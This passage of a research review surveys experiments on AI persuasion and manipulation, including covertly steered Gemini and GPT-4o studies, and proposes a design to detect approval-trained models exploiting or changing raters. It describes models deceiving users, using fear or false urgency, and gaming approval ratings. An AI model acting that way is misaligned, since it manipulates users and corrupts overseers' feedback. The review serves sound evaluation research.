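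The cause of the higher ratings is less clear, as in Cheng and colleagues' study of personal conflicts. Participants had chosen theories they found partly believable, so they may have enjoyed having their suspicions confirmed. The conversation may instead have convinced them, making its arguments look stronger.

This experiment comes close to separating the two failures because it has an approximate gold label and collects both a rating and two measurements of belief from the same people. But it too lacks ratings of new material from both groups, such as ratings of two answers about the theory, one supportive and one critical, neither written by the persuading model.

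At the end of the experiment, people who had heard the case for a theory learned that the AI had misled them, then talked to a second copy that rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 17.7 points and ended below where it had started. The researchers measured belief after this conversation but did not report ratings of the second copy. Those ratings would have shown how newly persuaded people judged an AI that contradicted them, although the warning about deception would have complicated the comparison.

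The correction shows that people can give up such beliefs quickly. But it came minutes after the persuasion, and participants had to answer questions confirming they understood that they had heard false statements. Someone who gets the same arguments from an ordinary chatbot would receive no such warning and might repeat them to friends for weeks before hearing a rebuttal.

The experiment also did not include a model trained on the participants' ratings. Researchers had told GPT-4o which side to take, so the results show what people would reward but not what a model would learn from training on those rewards. There is only indirect evidence that training on approval would make a model more persuasive. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, models that flattered participants were more likely to change their answers, even after adjustment for how much the participants had resisted. However,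 the researchers did not vary flattery at random, so a model could have flattered someone because the conversation was already going well.

### Results with newer models

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) again tested arguments against conspiracy theories, using GPT-5.2. This time the participants already believed the theories, rating their belief at about 80 out of 100 on average. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about the theory but by only 1.4 points after one about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs, so drift explains little of the effect.

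An earlier experiment with a GPT-4 model removed possible causes one at a time. Telling the AI not to use facts or reasoned arguments reduced the change in belief from 10.9 points to 3.8. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, and neither did asking for their belief before they explained their reasons. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points or more, so these two changes may have had smaller effects.

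These newer results cover only arguments against conspiracy theories. The 2026 study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues provides evidence that current models can persuade people of other positions. Its models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and in the first two experiments the AI moved policy opinions by an average of 13.9 points compared with a non-political chat. The AI was more persuasive than every group of people tested, including champion debaters whom the researchers had coached on how it argued.

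*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) covers advice from models with hidden incentives. People's beliefs shifted by an average of 15.8 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15.7 with GPT-4o. These are absolute shifts, which count movement in either direction and include ordinary inconsistency between two ratings, so they overstate how far the models moved people towards a chosen position.

### How long the change lasts

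In the 2025 study, people retained between 36% and 42% of their immediate change in opinion one month after talking to GPT-4o. In the 2026 study, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3) when measured five to ten months after the conversation. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable.

If 40% of the effect survived each month, only about 1% would remain after five months. The later study found that about 14% remained, so the loss probably slows after the first few weeks. The two studies used different models and participants, so this comparison is rough. Still, an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as people telling researchers what they want to hear.

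Repeated conversations could keep a change alive. Suppose that each monthly conversation about an issue moves someone by ten points and that 40% of the accumulated change survives until the next one. The total change after each conversation would be 10 points, then 14, then 15.6, and would approach

10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 points

This calculation assumes that every conversation is equally persuasive. But people may become harder to persuade once they have heard the main arguments, or easier to persuade as they come to trust the model.

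Persuasion does not seem to build steadily within a single conversation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their belief after every message from GPT-5. A clustering method divided 84 people into two groups. One group of 44 ended only about four points closer to the model's position, while the other 40 people ended about 44 points closer. Most of the second group's movement came early and partly reversed later. The average shift of about 23 points describes neither group well, although the method can exaggerate a division when people vary more smoothly.

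### Repeated encounters with the same assistant

Jones and colleagues tested how an assistant's record affects later persuasion. In their third experiment, participants discussed four questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. Half of the participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against an answer that the participant had given correctly and with an average confidence of 95%. These are the shares of people who switched to the wrong answer:

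| Feedback after each question | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer shown | 67% | 21% |
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |

Accepting the wrong answer is a form of approval. Everyone faced the same kind of argument in the last conversation, so the large difference between the columns with feedback comes from what people had learned about the model. Without feedback, the difference was not statistically significant, so four consistently wrong answers had not made people noticeably more cautious.

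Feedback protected people from a model that had been wrong, but it also made them vulnerable to one they had learned to trust. Raters can change in this way without forming a false belief, because a person can correctly learn that an assistant is usually right and then be less careful when it is wrong. An evaluator who tested only the assistant's first answer would miss this change.

Trust did not clearly grow when people got no feedback. In the second experiment, the model's success rate showed no systematic trend across the first four conversations, and people already relied on it heavily at the start. Afterwards, they rated a consistently wrong model as making more mistakes than a consistently right one (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but the wrong model changed people's answers just as often in the last conversation. People can therefore report suspicion of the assistant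 in a questionnaire without acting on it.

These experiments lasted one session, and each conversation covered a new question, so they could not show whether repeated arguments strengthen a single belief. The researchers also told participants not to look up the initial questions and excluded those who reported using outside sources. Outside the laboratory, some people would check an answer and get feedback that way, though Ding and colleagues found that few people inspected even a link they were shown.

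Researchers have begun to follow persuasion over longer periods. *Talk2AI* (2026) contains more than 30,000 turns from repeated persuasive conversations, with persuasion measured after each session. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question. To answer it, researchers could randomly vary how many monthly conversations people have about the same issue, then measure everyone's opinion at the same time after the last one.

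## Google DeepMind's tests for harmful manipulation

Persuasion experiments usually record what people say they believe after a conversation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) also measured what people then did, such as signing a petition or risking part of a bonus. The Google DeepMind researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

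Google DeepMind's researchers define manipulation as persuasion that gets around a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion instead gives people evidence they can weigh for themselves.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups of about equal size. The first group talked to a version of Gemini instructed to covertly promote one option using particular manipulative tactics. The second talked to a version with the same kind of covert goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to invent information or deceive anyone. The third read a set of cards instead of talking to an AI.

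### One participant's investment

An American in the finance study might have gone through these steps:

1. She learns that she is testing an AI investment platform and reads about two funds. One tracks the world's 500 largest companies and might gain 8% in a good year or lose 2% in a bad one. The other buys newer technology companies and might gain or lose 25% or more.
2. She divides an imaginary $1,000 between them, aiming for the highest profit over five years. She puts $600 in the stable fund and $400 in the risky one.
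3. She discusses the choice with Gemini for at least five exchanges. Gemini has instructions to promote the risky fund.
4. She divides the money again, this time with $300 in the stable fund and $700 in the risky one. Most of her money is now in the fund that Gemini promoted, so she counts as having reversed her belief.
5. The platform locks her plan and offers her a meeting with a professional adviser about applying it to her own finances.
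6. She receives an extra $1, which she can keep or invest in her locked plan. The platform tells her that a replay of past markets will double the invested money, leave it unchanged or halve it.

If Gemini had promoted the stable fund, which she already preferred, it could only have strengthened her belief. The researchers would have counted her belief as strengthened only if she had moved at least half of the remaining money into the stable fund, raising it from $600 to $800 or more. They had invented the funds and the replay, and told participants so afterwards.

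In the policy studies, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements and could then ask to see a health adviser or give up part of a bonus for a trial supply. The campaign groups and supplements were fictitious.

Actions that require people to give something up, such as money, help to rule out a demand effect, in which people report a new belief because they guess that the researchers want one. Someone who is only being polite has less reason to give up money. But the actions do not all measure the same thing. A signature counted only if the petition supported the side that Gemini or the cards had promoted, so signatures would rise if more people ended up on that side, even if nobody became more willing to sign a petition.

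By contrast, the investor's extra dollar seems to have counted whichever fund she preferred, even if she had rejected Gemini's advice, so it measures confidence in her own plan. Investing the dollar was also not clearly a mistake, because if the three results were equally likely, it would be worth (2 + 1 + 0.50) / 3 ≈ $1.17 on average.

### Gemini compared with one-sided cards

The shares below come from the published counts. Each belief figure covers only the people whose starting belief made that change possible.

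| Outcome | Cards | Gemini with a covert goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: belief reversed | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: belief reversed | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
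| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: belief reversed | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In finance, Gemini had a much larger effect on beliefs than on actions. In policy, both versions produced significantly more signatures than the cards did, but not significantly more donations. None of the differences in health-related actions was significant.

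Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. Among people who already leaned towards the promoted fund or had no preference, 316 of those who talked to the manipulative version strengthened their belief and 328 did not. Of those given the cards, 99 strengthened their belief and 489 did not. The odds ratio is (316 / 328) / (99 / 489) ≈ 4.76, although the share of people who strengthened their belief was only about three times as high with the manipulative version (49%) as with the cards (17%).

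These ratios measure how much more Gemini influenced people than the cards did, and the cards were one-sided too. In finance, they gave three arguments for the promoted fund and three against the other. Suppose that 10% of people would have strengthened their belief without reading anything. The cards would then have added seven percentage points and Gemini 39, but the experiment would show only the 32-point difference between them.

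A comparison with a group that read nothing would have shown the full effect. If the researchers chose at random which fund Gemini promoted, as they did for the cards, they could also compare people steered in opposite directions, as in the conspiracy experiments.

The comparison with cards matters most for the health results, where the version of Gemini with a covert goal strengthened the beliefs of 50% of people and the cards strengthened those of 58%, an odds ratio of 0.73. This does not mean that talking to Gemini weakened beliefs compared with getting no advice. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group and were far more persuasive than the finance cards, which summarised analysts' opinions.

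Participants also rated the covert-goal version less helpful on health (2.71 out of 5) than on finance (3.90) or policy (4.25), and found it more repetitive on health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health topics may have kept it close to its instructions and made the conversation less engaging.

They conclude that Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health. But the manipulative version strengthened a larger share of beliefs in health (59%) than in finance (49%). Its odds ratio for health was close to 1 because the cards did about as well there. The ranking therefore partly reflects the quality of the cards, and a developer could make the same model look more dangerous by using weaker ones.

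Unlike the cards, Gemini could also answer questions, and it may have supplied more arguments. The finance result might therefore partly show that people understand an investment better after discussing it. Adding a chat in which Gemini is told to present both funds fairly would help separate the effect of steering from that of conversation.

### Differences between countries

Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in five of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to take the actions on offer. The countries would therefore rank differently on beliefs than on behaviour.

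These comparisons pool the experimental groups within each country, so they show how often people changed their minds or acted, but not how much more Gemini influenced them than the cards did. Indian participants may have been readier to sign petitions or pay for supplements regardless of what they read. The researchers also adapted the policies, funds and bonuses to each country, so the differences may come partly from the materials. The differences are still a good reason not to assume that a result from American participants applies elsewhere.

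### Manipulative tactics and their success

Akbulut and colleagues separate the process of manipulation from its outcome. They regard trying to bypass someone's reasoning as harmful even when the attempt fails. They count the outcome as harmful only if the person's beliefs or behaviour change in a way that goes against their interests. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Researchers cannot ethically cause such harm in an experiment, so the team used small changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy.

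To measure the process, a language model read Gemini's replies in the policy conversations and looked for eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- disparaging or unfairly blaming another group
- raising doubts about other people or institutions
- making the participant doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the version with only a covert goal. Yet among people who started on the opposite side, about the same share reversed their belief with each version, 49% with the one told to manipulate and 46% with the covert-goal one. The published counts give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3 to 10 percentage points for this difference, so the extra cues may have had a moderate effect that the study did not detect.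 But the covert-goal version still did much better than the cards, so most of Gemini's advantage did not depend on the extra cues.

Individual cues also varied in how they related to belief change. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged another group or raised doubts about other people and institutions. No cue was significantly associated with behaviour. The researchers did not assign individual cues at random, so these correlations do not show which cues work. For example, Gemini may have turned to fear or guilt when someone was already resisting its arguments.

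The counts are uncertain. The language model agreed with experts on 94.8% of clear examples, but with human labellers on only 57.3% of a harder set of mostly borderline cases. Experts and laypeople also disagreed about what counted as manipulation. The difference between 30.3% and 8.8% is large enough to trust its direction, but a different judge might have produced quite different percentages.

None of the eight cues covers the selective use of true arguments. Both versions of Gemini had instructions to argue for one side and did not have to tell the participant. A reply could therefore contain no cues and still mislead by omission. This may help explain why the version with fewer cues was nearly as persuasive as the other.

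### What participants thought of Gemini

The investor's two decisions work like an anchor item because the funds and the question stay the same. The experiment also has a comparison group, which the main anchor studies lacked. It therefore provides good evidence that a conversation with Gemini can change what people believe and, in some cases, how they act. This is a form of rater change, but the participants did not go on to rate other outputs, so the effect of the change on approval is unknown.

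The experiment provides much less evidence about blind spots. The two funds were invented, so there was no correct way to divide money between them, and participants did not judge whether particular claims were true. Akbulut and colleagues therefore could not calculate a false positive rate. They also prompted Gemini to persuade instead of training it on the participants' approval.

But the researchers did ask participants to rate the model. In the policy studies, the version told to manipulate scored 4.24 out of 5 for helpfulness, and the one with only a covert goal scored 4.25. Enjoyment ratings were also almost identical. Participants found the manipulative version slightly less balanced (3.50 compared with 3.70), so some of them apparently noticed a difference. This had little effect on their overall approval, even though manipulative cues were more than three times as common in that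 version. Training a model on those helpfulness ratings would have done little to discourage the cues.

In health, the version instructed to manipulate scored higher for helpfulness than the covert-goal version (3.16 compared with 2.71) and reversed more beliefs (55% compared with 41%). A developer choosing between the two on helpfulness would have picked the manipulative one. The covert-goal version may have scored lower because it was unusually dull, and people who had just changed their minds may have rated Gemini more highly as a result. These ratings suggest that approval can reward manipulation, but they don't show whether the model did so by changing raters' beliefs or by exploiting their fixed blind spots.

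### Predicting belief change from a conversation

Another measure of the text might predict success even if the number of manipulative cues doesn't. *The Hidden Puppet Master* tested this on conversations in which 1,035 people in the UK and the US asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. For example, a participant might ask whether to start investing. Before and after the chat, they would rate how much they agreed that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

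GPT-4o had a hidden incentive in four of the six conditions. In two of them the incentive was harmful, for example to increase the user's dependence on the model, and in the other two it was beneficial. The odds that a user moved towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the incentive was harmful.

The average absolute shift of about 16 points includes the conditions without a hidden incentive. The median signed change was close to zero, and the published effect size implies that ratings rose by about three points on average. This average combines people whom GPT-4o was steering in different directions with people it was not steering at all, so the effect of any one incentive could have been larger.

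The researchers then used GPT-4o to apply nine scores from earlier work on detecting manipulation, deception and persuasion. Eight had no significant correlation with the size of the belief change. The exception, a rating of overall persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. This supports the distinction that Akbulut and colleagues draw, because scores designed to detect manipulation in a text were poor predictors of how much the reader's beliefs changed.

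Four language models did better when asked to predict the change directly. Each model received the conversation, the statement and the person's first rating, then estimated the second rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. Adding the person's demographic details and personality scores did not consistently help.

A correlation of 0.46 accounts for about 21% of the variation in belief change. The best model's typical error was 20 points, compared with about 22 for guessing the average change for everyone. Some of that improvement may have come from the first rating, since a person who starts at 95 has little room to move up. The transcripts also included the participants' messages, so the models could sometimes have read a person saying they were convinced. Predictions from the first rating alone, and from the assistant's messages alone, would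 show how much the assistant's words contribute.

These predictions are too imprecise to replace measurements from people. They might still help someone train a persuasive model, because a reward model only has to rank candidate replies better than chance.

### How developers use manipulation tests

Google DeepMind treats manipulation mainly as a form of misuse. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines capability levels at which a model could contribute to severe harm without further safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. The company introduced a manipulation level in September 2025, and the April 2026 version of the framework still describes it as exploratory.

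The framework requires testing before the first public release of a new frontier model. If a model comes close enough to the level to trigger an alert, the company assesses the risk and plans a response, which may include safety training and monitoring. The company can release a model that has reached the level only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, based partly on a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are adequate.

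Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers manipulation as one of four risk areas. Akbulut and colleagues describe the experiments behind its manipulation results in more detail. King explains in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (2026) that the company bases its manipulation tests on these experiments. Google DeepMind plans to study audio, video, images and AI agents, and is looking for ethical ways to test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the misuse risks of a newer model.

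Other developers also address harmful manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes it among the dual-use capabilities that the company assesses, alongside cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Akbulut and colleagues cite documents from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI that refer to manipulation or related ideas. A reference in a model card can mean anything from a written rule to an experiment with thousands of people, so it is weak evidence of how thoroughly a company has tested its models.

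Outside researchers have measured whether models will attempt to persuade people of harmful things. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all such requests, including on mass murder. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on uncontroversially harmful topics. This measures process, so a low score shows that a model usually refuses, but a high score does not show that its arguments would convince anyone.

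These tests mostly measure what a model does when it is told to persuade or manipulate. That is useful for studying misuse, but a model trained on approval might manipulate people without being told to. Akbulut and colleagues came closest to measuring this when they told Gemini only to help simulated users reach a decision, and 1.9% of its replies contained a manipulative cue. The simulations are an imperfect guide, because when Gemini was instructed to manipulate, cues were more than twice as common in them as in the matching conversations with people (64.5% compared with 30.3%). But a developer could repeat the test without instructions to manipulate on real users, before and after a round of training on their ratings, to see whether the training made manipulation more common.

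## An experiment that would separate the two failures

Akbulut and colleagues measured beliefs before and after a conversation in a randomised experiment, but they had instructed their model to persuade. Wen and colleagues trained models to win approval and checked the outputs against gold labels, but did not ask what their evaluators believed. To separate blind spots from changes in raters' beliefs, a single randomised experiment would need to train a model to win approval, check its outputs against gold labels, measure raters' beliefs before and after exposure to the model, and compare exposed raters with fresh ones.

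| Study | Trained a model on approval | Gold label | Beliefs before and after | Fresh and exposed raters compared | Exposure randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Yes, from simulated users | In part | No | No | No |
| Wen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Han and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | In part | No | No | No | No |
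| Chen and colleagues | No | No | No | In part | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | No | Approximate | After only | No | Yes |
| Naveed and Fain | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | No | No | Preferences | No | Yes |
| Shi and colleagues | No | No | Preferences | No | Yes |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | No, on belief change | For single claims | Yes | No | Yes |
| Costello, Pelrine and colleagues | No | Approximate | Yes | No | Yes |
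| Jones and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Akbulut and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

None of the studies that trained a model on approval measured people's beliefs before and after they used it. Han and colleagues, who trained Meta's chatbot to get hearts, are the only ones in the table who both trained on approval and randomly assigned real users, but they had no gold labels.

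Almost no study compares fresh raters with exposed ones. Newcomers to Chatbot Arena had probably already used other chatbots, so they weren't fresh. Jones and colleagues compared people who had met a reliable assistant with people who had met an unreliable one, but they decided in advance which side the assistant would argue. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk see a similar gap in research on annotators' stress. They argue that attributing a pattern in a model's replies to raters' states requires direct evidence from raters or a controlled annotation experiment.

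### Random exposure, then a blind test

The experiment needs two versions of one model, the old one from before training on approval and the trained one from after it. It could run as follows:

1. Researchers save a few hundred outputs from each version and obtain gold labels from experts who don't know which version wrote them.
2. They randomly assign each rater to spend two weeks with the old model's outputs or the trained model's. Both groups see answers to the same prompts and do the same amount of work.
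3. Each rater then judges 40 new outputs, 20 from each model, in random order and without knowing the source. Half of each model's outputs are right.
4. The raters answer factual questions, some on topics that came up during the two weeks and some on topics that did not.
5. Four weeks later, they judge 40 more outputs and answer the factual questions again.

The group that sees the old model's outputs controls for practice and fatigue, and its members have not yet seen the trained model's outputs. But any change that both models cause will cancel out when the groups are compared. To measure the old model's influence, researchers could add a third group that sees no outputs until the test, much as Ibrahim and colleagues included people who used no chatbot.

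Each rater judges both models because some raters are much harsher than others. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, a study of a deployed agent, Zhang and Esposito (2026) found that two reviewers of the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, and that a change of reviewers flattened the trend in the raw scores. The agent's reliability also shifted between logged updates, which is a reason to save the models' outputs before the experiment instead of generating them during it.

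The questions within a topic have to share facts. A false belief about one QuALITY story is unlikely to affect a verdict on another, so that task could reveal lazier checking but hardly any carried-over beliefs. Questions about gardening or one country's history would work better. Researchers could also give half of each group the gardening questions and the other half the history questions. Each topic would then be familiar to some raters and new to others, so a difference between familiar and new topics could not come from one subject being harder.

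Giving every rater two weeks with one model and then two weeks with the other would seem to save money, since each person could serve as their own comparison. But the first model may still influence the rater during the second period. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that averaging the two periods gives

Estimate = true effect + δ / 2

where δ is the carryover among people who started with the comparison condition minus the carryover among people who started with the treatment. Suppose that exposure to the trained model raises approval by six points, and that three of those points remain after the rater switches to the old model. If nothing carries over in the other direction, δ is −3 and the estimate is only 4.5 points.

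A statistical test for carryover offers little protection. When Liu and Zhang added a gap of 0.20 points to real survey answers on a three-point scale, the usual test failed to detect it. This experiment is also meant to measure carryover, so each rater should get only one kind of exposure. The blind test briefly exposes every rater to both models, but researchers can check whether this matters by looking at each rater's first few verdicts.

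### What each failure predicts

These are invented false positive rates for the blind test. They assume that raters always approve 70% of right outputs.

| What training did | Raters exposed to old model, judging old outputs | Raters exposed to old model, judging trained outputs | Raters exposed to trained model, judging old outputs | Raters exposed to trained model, judging trained outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
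| Neither failure | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Exploited blind spots only | 30% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Changed raters only | 30% | 30% | 42% | 42% |
| Both | 30% | 50% | 34% | 62% |

If the trained model only exploits blind spots, both groups accept its wrong outputs equally often. If it only changes raters, the raters it has changed also accept more of the old model's errors. The overall approval rates in the last row (50%, 60%, 52% and 66%) match those in the example that introduced the output part and the rater part.

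In that mixed case, exposure raises the false positive rate by four points on the old model's outputs and by 12 on the trained model's. Raters may make the extra errors because they picked up beliefs that the trained model's answers often rely on, or because they recognise the model's style and trust it. Researchers could have another model rewrite both sets of outputs in one neutral style and give these versions to some of the raters. If the eight-point difference disappeared for those raters, style would be the likelier explanation.

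The factual questions help identify what changed. Raters who adopted a false belief should get more questions wrong on the topics they saw, and should approve more outputs that depend on that belief, whichever model wrote them. Raters who stopped checking may answer the questions as well as anyone else but accept more errors on every topic.

Even if raters with more false beliefs approve more wrong outputs, the beliefs may not be the cause, because some raters may just be more credulous. A better test is to correct one false belief in a random half of the exposed raters just before they judge the outputs. If the corrected half approves fewer outputs that rely on that belief than the other half does, the belief was affecting approval.

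The blind test would miss trust that depends on knowing which model wrote an answer. Researchers could add a short set of outputs at the end with the source shown. This set has to come last, or raters would learn from it to recognise each model.

### Poorer judgment or a lower bar

A rise in the false positive rate can mean that raters have become worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones, or that they have become more willing to approve outputs in general. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, distinguishes these two changes. It assumes that every output gives the rater some impression of quality, that correct outputs make a better impression on average, and that the rater approves any output whose impression exceeds a cut-off.

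Let H be the share of right outputs that raters approve and F the false positive rate. If the impressions from right and wrong outputs follow normal distributions with the same spread, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 30% becomes −0.52. Raters' d′ measures how well they distinguish right outputs from wrong ones, and is 0 if they do no better than guessing. Their c measures how demanding they are, and is negative if they approve readily.

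| Change | Right outputs approved | Wrong outputs approved | Overall approval | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70% | 30% | 50% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Raters lower their bar | 80% | 42% | 61% | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| Raters discriminate less well | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong outputs become more convincing | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.5 | −0.3 |

A lower threshold for approval and more convincing errors raise approval by almost the same amount, but only the more convincing errors reduce d′, which measures how well raters tell correct answers from wrong ones. Raters can also lose half of this ability while overall approval stays at 50%, so a company that tracked only approval would miss the decline.

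The value of c can be misleading when researchers compare two models. It is −0.3 both when raters lower their cut-off and when the raters stay the same but wrong outputs become more convincing. This happens because c measures the cut-off from the midpoint between typical right and typical wrong outputs, and that midpoint rises when the wrong ones look better. Researchers should therefore use c to compare groups of raters on the same outputs.

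A false belief can push d′ below zero on the topic it concerns. If the man who thinks antibiotics cure colds approves 30% of right answers about colds and 70% of wrong ones, his d′ on that topic is −1.0, though it may still be 1.0 on other topics. An average across topics could hide the negative value, so researchers need to calculate d′ separately for outputs that depend on the tested beliefs.

Researchers can help check the assumption of equal spread by recalculating H and F at each level of rater confidence, but the payment has to reward honest confidence ratings. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues paid evaluators who claimed full confidence $9 for a correct verdict and $1 for a wrong one. At 75% confidence, they paid $4 and $2. An evaluator who thought a verdict had a 60% chance of being correct could expect $5.80 for claiming certainty and only $3.20 for choosing 75%. Wen and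 colleagues warn against treating these ratings as true probabilities.

The evaluators' verdicts on the questions that both models answered correctly could still supply H to go with the published false positive rates.

### How many raters the experiment needs

Suppose that raters exposed to the old model approve 60% of the trained model's outputs and raters exposed to the trained model approve 66%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, the experiment needs

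(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.66 × 0.34) / 0.06² ≈ 1,011

independent judgments in each group. Judgments by one rater are correlated, so this number needs the same correction as labels from raters who drift together. With a correlation of 0.1 and 20 judgments per rater, the design effect (the factor by which the number must grow) is

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

The experiment therefore needs 1,011 × 2.9 / 20 ≈ 147 raters per group. Each rater makes 40 judgments in total, but the 20 in this calculation are only those about the trained model's outputs.

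Asking each rater for more judgments soon helps very little. With 40 judgments of the trained model's outputs per rater, the experiment would still need 124 raters per group, and no number of judgments could reduce that below about 101. The correlation matters much more. If it were 0.3, the experiment would need 339 raters per group, and the difference in severity that Zhang and Esposito found suggests that 0.1 may be optimistic. A pilot study should measure the correlation first.

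| Comparison | Invented difference | Raters per group |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of all the trained model's outputs | 60% and 66% | 147 |
| Approval of its wrong outputs only | 50% and 62% | 51 |
| Whether exposure has more effect on trained outputs than on old ones | 6 points and 2 points | About 213 |
| Approval after four weeks, if 40% of the effect remains | 60% and 62.4% | About 937 |

A test that uses only wrong outputs needs far fewer raters because, in this example, all the extra approval goes to those outputs. The delayed test needs by far the most raters. The 40% comes from the persuasion experiments, and approval might fade faster or more slowly than opinions did. With 147 raters per group, a null result after four weeks would not show that the raters had recovered.

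### Guessing what the researchers want

Raters who suspect that the study is about being won over by an AI may approve more to be helpful, or less to prove that they are hard to fool. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) measured how strongly people respond to such guesses by giving hints in 11 standard tasks with about 19,000 participants. Telling participants that the researchers expected people to do more or less than usual moved their behaviour by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, and asking them to do so as a favour moved it by 0.6.

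Even the smaller shift, 0.13 standard deviations, would matter. Under the assumptions above, raters' average approval over 20 outputs has a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points, so the shift would be about 2.4 points, or 40% of a six-point effect. A demand effect would cancel out if it were the same in both groups, but it would distort the result if raters in one group were more likely to guess the experiment's purpose, for example because the trained model's flattery made them suspicious.

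The direction is hard to predict. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 effects from 52 studies that told participants what to expect or hinted at it. On average, participants moved towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations, but the expected range for a new study ran from 0.89 towards it to 0.46 away from it.

Researchers can reduce the problem by giving both groups the same instructions, never mentioning that there are two models, and mixing the factual questions with unrelated ones. They can then use the method of de Quidt and colleagues to bound what remains. In each group, they would tell some raters that the researchers expect high approval and others that the researchers expect low approval. If raters exposed to the trained model who were told "low" still approve more than raters in the other group who were told "high",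 an ordinary demand effect is unlikely to explain the difference. This assumes that people tend to go along with the hint, as they did on average in those 11 tasks.

### Asking about beliefs beforehand

Measuring beliefs before exposure shows how much each rater's beliefs changed, but answering the questions may affect how raters behave afterward. A rater who has just answered a question about pruning roses may read the model's advice on roses more carefully, or may repeat the same answer later to seem consistent.

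*Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared survey experiments with and without repeated measurements in six studies. The results tended to be the same, and repeated measurements made them more precise. A larger study, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025), ran six experiments with 13,163 Americans and randomly varied whether people answered the question once or twice. Measuring twice made the effects about 20% smaller (95% interval 11.5% to 28.5%) but roughly halved the standard error.

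Suppose that exposure shifts a belief by 5 points. Asking only afterwards might give an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 2. Asking twice would give an average estimate of 4 with a standard error of 1, so its typical error would be √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 points, smaller than the 2 points from asking only afterwards. But if the true shift were 15 points and asking twice gave an average estimate of 12, its typical error would be √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.2 points, and asking only afterwards would be better.

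The shrinkage was much larger among people who could correctly say whether their answer had changed, which suggests that some of them were trying to be consistent. Jordan and colleagues caution that the treatment affected who answered correctly, so this comparison is not a fair experiment. They also took all their measurements within a single survey, and two weeks of exposure could produce a different result.

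Solomon's four-group design avoids having to guess. A random half of each exposure group answers the factual questions beforehand, and the other half answers them only afterwards. The effect of asking is then

(trained − old, asked beforehand) − (trained − old, not asked)

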